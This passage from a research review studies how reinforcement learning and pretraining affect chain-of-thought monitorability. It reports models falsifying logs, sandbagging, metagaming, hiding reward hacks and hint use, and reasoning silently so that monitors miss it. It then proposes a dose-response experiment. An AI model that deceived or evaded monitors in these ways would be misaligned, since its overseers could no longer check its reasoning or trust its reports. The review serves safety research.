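| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Underperforming on questions | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. OpenAI says the model might have improved on the log test because it stopped writing metagaming thoughts, while still acting on them. OpenAI is still working on a way to tell whether this happened.

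### The fall in GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra gives stronger evidence of a decline in monitorability, because the decline appeared in OpenAI's direct tests and not only in the proxies. The model's system card (the safety document published with it), quoted in the post *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* also quotes a finding that Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most output lengths, so short answers alone can't account for the difference.

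Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers believed Astra was doing less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 position paper that asked developers to report such changes.

The decline is consistent with the 2025 result, which covered only the scale of training at that time. It doesn't establish that additional reinforcement learning caused the drop, because Astra and its predecessors are finished models that can differ in many other ways. For example, the cause could have been present in the model before reinforcement learning began.

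### What perplexity has to do with silent reasoning

In November 2026, OpenAI published research on which stages of development affect monitorability, using CoT controllability and no-CoT capability (how hard a problem the model can solve without writing any reasoning) as proxies. Lower perplexity in the base model and some architecture changes improved no-CoT capability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could both raise controllability.

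Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each token in a passage, take the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Pretraining reduces the logarithm of perplexity, which is why the blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity "essentially pretraining loss".

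Better prediction can require silent reasoning. Suppose a web page contains the sentence "Mira bought 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gave away 6, so she has 30 left." Two models predict its last four words, treated here as one token each.

| Next word | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| she | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| has | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| left | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **Perplexity** | **2.36** | **1.27** |

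The whole difference comes from the number. The sentence doesn't include the working, so a model can predict "30" reliably only by doing the arithmetic internally. People often leave out working, and pretraining rewards a model for filling it in.

However, most words in ordinary text need no arithmetic, so a small improvement in perplexity could reflect a better grasp of spelling, facts or style. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) nevertheless collects evidence that perplexity and silent reasoning are strongly correlated across models. In it, draganover concludes that developers who compete to lower perplexity will make their models harder to monitor, and asks all developers to publish figures for both. The request is timely because OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed perplexity as a shared measure of model intelligence.

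Architecture can add to the effect. Korbak and colleagues' case for monitoring depends on a transformer having a fixed number of layers. A looped transformer weakens that limit by running its intermediate results through the same layers several times before writing each token. draganover cites press reports that Astra is a looped transformer.

Astra's abilities are consistent with those reports. *Think Fast* studied what models can do without written reasoning, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the same team, tested Astra on the same tasks. A time horizon of ten minutes means the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person ten minutes. The team put Astra's time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, within a wider range of eight minutes to an hour. The estimate is imprecise because Astra solved nearly everything in the test set. The team's median forecast,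 based on data up to April 2026, had been that models could pass seven minutes by 2028.

Astra improved especially on tasks that need one step after another, including puzzles and chains of look-ups. Korbak and colleagues expected written reasoning to remain necessary for these tasks. A looped design would help with them directly, though better pretraining could also have contributed to the improvement.

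Other developers' models may be moving the same way. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) covers the models that the UK AI Security Institute tests before release. It reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. Recent models could solve harder mathematics problems without writing out their working, and they were better at leaving out specified content when instructed to.

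Models still struggled to keep the content out of their reasoning when that reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. The institute measured this only under explicit instructions, so the results don't indicate how often models keep such content out in ordinary use.

### Why the two controllability results differ

The March study found that controllability fell during reinforcement learning, while the November study found that reinforcement learning can raise it. Both can be right, because the studies involved different models and very different rewards. The March result comes from a seven-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics starting from a base model, and the November result comes from OpenAI's own models and methods.

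Rewarding a model for correct mathematics doesn't reward it for following instructions about its wording, so that skill can weaken. Commercial developers also train models to follow instructions in their answers, and the skill could carry over to the reasoning. Chen, McCarthy and colleagues assume some carry-over when they use their benchmark as a proxy. They also found that GPT-5.1 had more control than GPT-5. They report a suggestion that learning to adjust how long it thinks gave GPT-5.1 broader control over its reasoning, but nobody has tested that explanation.

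If instruction-following is responsible, controllability and monitorability could rise together. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, instruction-following questions produced some of the largest gains in monitorability. A model might learn to disclose more by default and also get better at withholding something when told to. A rise in controllability alone therefore doesn't show that the reasoning has become less informative.

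Model-generated data also complicates the comparison, because a model can acquire control by imitating another model before its own reinforcement learning begins. Several of OpenAI's models also had their reasoning graded by accident, which may have influenced the results. To separate these causes, a developer would need to start several runs from the same checkpoint, vary one factor at a time and compare reasoning chains of similar length.

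### Ability from pretraining, habits from outcome training

Developers can measure a base model's perplexity before reinforcement learning begins, so later outcome training can't have produced it. If that perplexity predicts how much the finished model can do without writing out its reasoning, pretraining probably supplies much of that ability.

The correlation can still overstate the effect of pretraining. Developers who spend more on pretraining may also spend more on reinforcement learning, so the models with the lowest perplexity may also have had the most outcome training. Outcome training can itself teach a model to solve problems without writing out its reasoning, as it did on the loan task. Testing the same model without a chain of thought immediately before and after reinforcement learning would help separate the two effects.

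A model that can solve a problem without a chain of thought could leave its reasoning out, but it won't necessarily do so. Dhoot and colleagues found that models usually decoded a hint in writing even when they could decode it without writing out the steps. Whether such a habit survives may depend on outcome training, and the equation for how habits spread suggests that the same training could preserve it in one model and gradually remove it in another.

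As a hypothetical example, suppose 90% of a model's attempts include full working, the learning rate is 0.5, and a length penalty subtracts 0.05 from the reward for each of those attempts.

| Model | Accuracy with full working | Accuracy without it | Change in the share with full working, per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak silent reasoning | 80% | 20% | +2.5 points |
| Strong silent reasoning | 80% | 79% | −0.2 points |

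The first model learns to write out its working more often, because the extra accuracy far outweighs the penalty. The second gains almost nothing from writing out its working and slowly stops. A developer who had tested this reward on the first model would have seen no sign of danger. But better pretraining could turn the first model into the second, with the same reward and number of updates.

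## Can a dose-response curve be drawn?

Researchers cannot yet draw a dose-response curve. There appears to be no published formula relating faithfulness or monitorability to the amount of outcome training, and the existing measurements are too different to combine into one curve. Researchers have drawn such curves for related quantities, such as how far a model can optimise an imperfect reward before its answers get worse. Those curves show what a faithfulness study would need, and a first study could use small models.

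### What a curve requires

A dose-response curve needs four things:

- *One model lineage.* Every point comes from the same starting model, so that differences in pretraining can't explain the trend.
- *Several doses.* Two points fix a straight line but can't show whether the line is really a curve.
- *One fixed measure.* The questions, the judge and the scoring stay the same at every checkpoint.
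- *A control.* A second copy goes through the same number of updates without the reward under study. If it changes just as much, the reward isn't the cause.

### A law for too much optimisation

The best-known curve of this kind is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). It describes training against a reward model, which predicts people's preferences imperfectly, so its score can keep rising after the answers have started to get worse.

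Collecting human judgments at every dose would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller proxy reward models learned from 90,000 of them. A language model that had already learned from human demonstrations then trained against a proxy, while the researchers tracked its gold score. As the dose they used d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Two formulas fitted the gold score R:

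reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β log d)

best-of-n sampling: R = d × (α − βd)

Best-of-n involves no training. The model writes n answers, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In both formulas, α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). If α is 1 and β is 0.4, which are invented values, the peak comes at a KL of about 20, and the gold score falls back to its starting value at a KL of about 148.

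Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, where the KL is about 6. The formula then accurately predicted scores for n up to 60,000, where the KL is about 10. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α worked for every proxy size and β changed smoothly with size, so they could also predict the maximum gold score for a given proxy.

The researchers found the formulas by trial and error, and the one for reinforcement learning can't be right near zero, where its slope is infinite. They also warn against using KL to compare methods, because reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL than best-of-n for the same improvement.

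Later work supports the shape of the curve more than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in √KL fit about as well.

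Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain where the square root comes from. Suppose the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For any positive number t, a model that has moved a KL of K from its starting point can have improved by at most K/t + tσ²/2. The value of t that makes this limit tightest is √(2K)/σ, which gives

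improvement ≤ σ√(2K)

Quadrupling the KL can therefore at most double the improvement. A second limit, set by the amount of preference data, grows even more slowly. Aouad and colleagues confirmed that limit with best-of-n and with a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates reinforcement learning, but they haven't yet tested it by training a model.

All these laws describe the quality of answers. Researchers could fit them because the gold model made true quality easy to measure at every dose. There is no similarly easy way to measure faithfulness outside artificial tasks.

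### Accuracy against compute

Researchers have also fitted accuracy to the amount of reinforcement learning itself. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)ᴮ)

C is the compute, R₀ the starting pass rate, A the ceiling, M the compute at which half the gain is reached, and B the steepness. An 8-billion-parameter model was tested on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems every 100 steps. A curve fitted to results from the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted those from the next 50,000.

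Khatri and colleagues left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits to make them more stable, but in several runs faithfulness or monitorability changed most at the start. The ceiling also depended on the training recipe. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. This matters for faithfulness because the same compute can produce different amounts of learning.

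*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared this S-curve with a straight line in the logarithm of compute. Over the first 200 steps of two runs, each explained more than 99% of the variation on average, and the two were often nearly indistinguishable. When the runs continued to step 350, at almost twice the compute, the run on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Predictions for coding and planning tests were less reliable than those for mathematics.

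A faithfulness score is usually noisier than accuracy, so its early points would predict later ones even less reliably. An S-curve is still a sensible first guess. Cheng, Huang and colleagues derive both formulas from a model, similar to the equation for how habits spread, in which training changes how often each reasoning strategy appears.

### The nearest thing to a faithfulness law

In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) fitted a curve relating models' reliance on their written steps to model size, not to the amount of training. In the test puzzle, the model tracks four letters in four boxes through up to 24 swaps, writing out the arrangement after each swap. Xin replaced one arrangement with a wrong one and checked whether the remaining steps and the answer followed from the wrong arrangement. A program can work out exactly what should follow, so the test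 needs no judge.

The share of answers that followed the false step rose from 16–18% in Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion parameters to 97–100% in those with 14 billion. An S-curve in the logarithm of model size explained 89% of the variation. Xin also compared each Qwen3 base model with its post-trained version. In models with at least 4 billion parameters, the difference was at most 0.03 on problems where the model's own earlier steps were correct. That comparison has only two points per model, before and after post-training, and post-training included more than outcome rewards. Like CIR, the test measures dependence on the steps, not disclosure.

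The blog post *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes earlier findings on monitorability as inconsistent. It addresses under what conditions reinforcement learning does harm, a different question from how much training it takes.

### The measurements so far

The table lists the main studies that followed a model through training or compared it before and after.

| Study | Dose and range | Dose points | Response measure | Shape |
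|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Steps, to well past the plateau | Several | Mentions of hints | Rise, then plateau |
| Guan and colleagues | Steps, early stages of two large runs | Several | g-mean² | Rise, then mostly flat |
| Xiong and colleagues | 0–800 steps | Several | g-mean² | Mostly an early rise, then slower change |
| Jia and colleagues, mathematics | Steps of 4,096 attempts | Several | Mentions of hints | Fall |
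| Yu and colleagues | 0–160,000 attempts | 2 for most tasks | CIR and SR | Up or down, depending on the task |
| Fu, Bao and colleagues | 0–2,000 steps | 4 | Ideal tasks out of six | Rise |
| Kirchner and colleagues | 0–7,000 steps | 3 | People's ability to check solutions | Fall |
| Anwar and colleagues, shortening | 0–200 steps | 3 | Legibility and coverage | Fall |
| Turpin and colleagues, original model | Start and end | 2 | Admissions of hint use | Nearly flat |
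| Yan and Hewitt | 0 to 120, 250 or 800 steps | Several | g-mean² | Low throughout |
| Howe and Carroll | 10 rounds | 10 | How often reasoning misleads a monitor | Steadily worse |
| Baker and colleagues, tests only | Share of the run | Several | Cheating caught | Rise |
| Baker and colleagues, with penalty | Share of the run | Several | Cheating caught | Fall to nearly zero |
| Google, reasoning graded | Start and end | 2 | Hacks not mentioned | Worse |
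| Dhoot and colleagues, OLMo 3 | Training stage | 4 | Concealed hints | Down, up, then level |

Nobody can convert these doses into a common unit, and the responses can move in opposite directions within a single run. The OLMo 3 row lists a sequence of different training methods rather than an amount of training. *Where does hint following and concealment arise*, the blog post on that experiment, calls the changes "non-monotone", so a line from the first stage to the last would leave out most of them.

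Several studies included a comparison run, but none tested what the same number of updates would have done with a reward that carried no information. Baker and colleagues isolated the effect of a penalty, and Yan and Hewitt compared one reward with another.

### Why two endpoints aren't enough

In the small Google run that Cheng describes, the share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The next table shows three invented paths that fit both figures exactly: a straight line, an S-curve in which the odds of a hack going unmentioned grow at a constant rate, and a sudden jump 60% of the way through the run.

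| Share of the run completed | Straight line | S-curve | Sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.2% | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| 25% | 17.5% | 15.5% | 11.2% |
| 50% | 23.8% | 21.2% | 11.2% |
| 75% | 30.1% | 28.2% | 36.4% |
| 100% | 36.4% | 36.4% | 36.4% |
| 200%, if the pattern continued | 61.6% | 72.2% | 36.4% |

If the developer had decided to stop once 20% of hacks went unmentioned, the right moment would be 35% of the way through training on the straight line, 45% on the S-curve and 60% with the jump. Doubling the training would do no further harm in one case and roughly double the problem in another.

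A single measurement at the halfway point would reveal the jump. Telling the S-curve from the straight line would be much harder, because they differ there by only 2.6 percentage points. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 2,000 hacks at that checkpoint.

### What else could bend the curve

Even with many checkpoints, a curve can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to faithfulness, such as questions getting easier for the model as it learns. Across all 25 of Xin's models, reliance on the written steps correlated at 0.99 with accuracy on those steps. In the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, post-training appeared to raise reliance from 38% to 85%, but accuracy on the steps also rose, from 53% to 93%. Someone who tested only that size might have concluded that post-training made the reasoning much more faithful. Counting only problems where the model's earlier steps were correct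 reduces this error but doesn't remove it.

Reasoning length also changes during training. For the smallest model Yu and colleagues trained, length correlated with CIR at 0.70 and with SR at 0.59. In OpenAI's two large runs, monitorability largely rose and fell with the number of reasoning tokens, including a considerable dip midway through the GPT-5.1 Codex Max run.

An average score can fall just because the mix of long and short chains changes. Suppose long chains score 0.8 and short ones 0.4. If training cuts the share of long chains from 70% to 30%, the average falls from 0.68 to 0.52, although neither kind has become less informative. Guan and colleagues saw something similar when they rewarded a model for obscure reasoning. Its chains shrank so much that monitorability per token rose at first. Halfway through training, the length stabilised but monitorability kept falling. Some chains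 ended up as filler, such as the word "Weasel".

Researchers should therefore report scores overall and at matched lengths. The overall score describes the reasoning a monitor will read, while the matched score shows whether anything besides length has changed. Shorter reasoning needn't be worse, as the title of *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) states.

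Pretraining limits how far any curve applies. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, and the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on many tests outside mathematics. A curve drawn from one model family could therefore have the wrong sign for another.

Another problem with hint tests is that the number of hints a model follows changes during training, so each score covers a different set of cases. Hacks change too, and Baker and colleagues observed that models found more complex and less detectable ones as OpenAI scaled up training. A falling detection rate could therefore mean that the hacks are harder to recognise, even if the model's reasoning describes them just as openly.

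Finally, some scores started too close to their limits to change much. The eight tasks that Yu and colleagues used to test worked examples began with a CIR of about 0.1, so without examples it could fall by at most 0.1. Xin's 14-billion-parameter base model already followed 97% of the false steps, so post-training could hardly have raised that figure. Xin also tried to plot reliance against the amount of pretraining, using checkpoints of OLMo 2, but none of them could do the puzzle well enough to give a meaningful result.

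### An experiment that could answer the question

The box puzzle would make a good first test because the number of swaps controls whether the model needs to write anything. Without written steps, Xin's capable models scored at chance on problems with four or more swaps, but the best solved 58% of those with two. An experiment could run as follows:

1. *Supervised start.* Fine-tune one base model on worked solutions, including some that openly follow a planted answer, until it acknowledges about 90% of the hints it follows. Stop while it still makes mistakes on the puzzles, so that outcome training has something to reinforce.
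2. *Reward type.* Reward some copies for correct answers on puzzles without hints, and others for choosing a planted wrong answer. Give each group a control that sees the same prompts but has its rewards shuffled among the attempts at each question.
3. *Task difficulty.* Run every version with two swaps and again with 16.
4. *Checkpoints.* Measure the model at the start and after 50, 100, 200, 400, 800, 1,600 and 3,200 updates. Save a copy every 50 updates as well, so that the researchers can go back and locate any sudden change.

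This gives eight conditions. At every checkpoint, the same tests would measure how often the model acknowledges hints not seen in training, how often its answer follows a false step, and how well it does without writing out its reasoning. Li and colleagues showed why faithfulness and monitorability need separate evidence, so a fixed monitor should also try to detect hint use, and a second monitor should try to do so from the answers alone.

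The researchers should record the dose in updates, attempts, reward gained and KL divergence from the starting model. They should leave out the usual drift penalty, which acts on the reasoning text. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, such a penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early.

Results from a puzzle might not carry over to ordinary work, so researchers could also run the same checkpoints on the monitorability tests that OpenAI has released. The company has added results from the full set of tests to the system cards of o3 and several GPT-5 models, so scores from finished models are already available for comparison.

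### How many cases and how many runs

Suppose the aim is to detect a fall in acknowledged hints from 90% to 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)² = 196

or about 200 cases per checkpoint. A case here is a question on which the model followed the hint. If it follows 20% of hints, 200 cases require 1,000 questions, and if training reduces that to 5%, they require 4,000.

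Comparing seven later checkpoints with the start gives seven chances of a false alarm, and a simple correction for this raises the number of cases needed to about 310. Judging errors also raise the number. If the judge misses 10% of real acknowledgements and wrongly reports an acknowledgement in 10% of the other cases, a true fall from 90% to 80% looks like a fall from 82% to 74%. Detecting that smaller fall takes about 420 cases, even before the correction for seven comparisons.

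Testing each model on more questions can't make up for too few training runs, because the same recipe can produce different models. Yan and Hewitt report that gpt-oss-20b's monitorability score (corrected g-mean²) on the coding task averages 0.27 over three runs, with a spread of 0.27. If faithfulness varied between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, detecting a 10-point difference between two conditions would take five or six runs of each. Eight conditions would take 40 to 48 runs.

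### Defining how much the reasoning can absorb

The amount of outcome training that supervised reasoning "can absorb" can then have an exact meaning:

absorbed dose = the smallest dose at which faithfulness falls below a floor set beforehand

The floor should depend on how the model will be used. A developer who can tolerate one unacknowledged influence in five would set it at 80%. The developer should set it before seeing the curve, to avoid picking whichever floor makes the planned training look safe. If the score falls below the floor and later recovers, the first crossing still counts, because a developer who stopped training at that point would have had an unsafe model.

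The curve would give a range for the dose at which faithfulness falls below the floor. With 200 cases, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way. If faithfulness fell by 5 points with each doubling of the dose, the true limit could be roughly half or twice the estimate. If no checkpoint fell below the floor, we could conclude only that the limit is more than 3,200 updates.

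At 128 attempts per update, the longest run would contain about 410,000 attempts, compared with about 5.3 million for R1-Zero. Khatri and colleagues and Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested their accuracy curves only at up to two or three times the compute used to fit them. By that standard, the experiment could support a prediction for a run of about 0.8 to 1.2 million attempts. Predicting a run as long as R1-Zero's would require extending the checkpoints by three more doublings.
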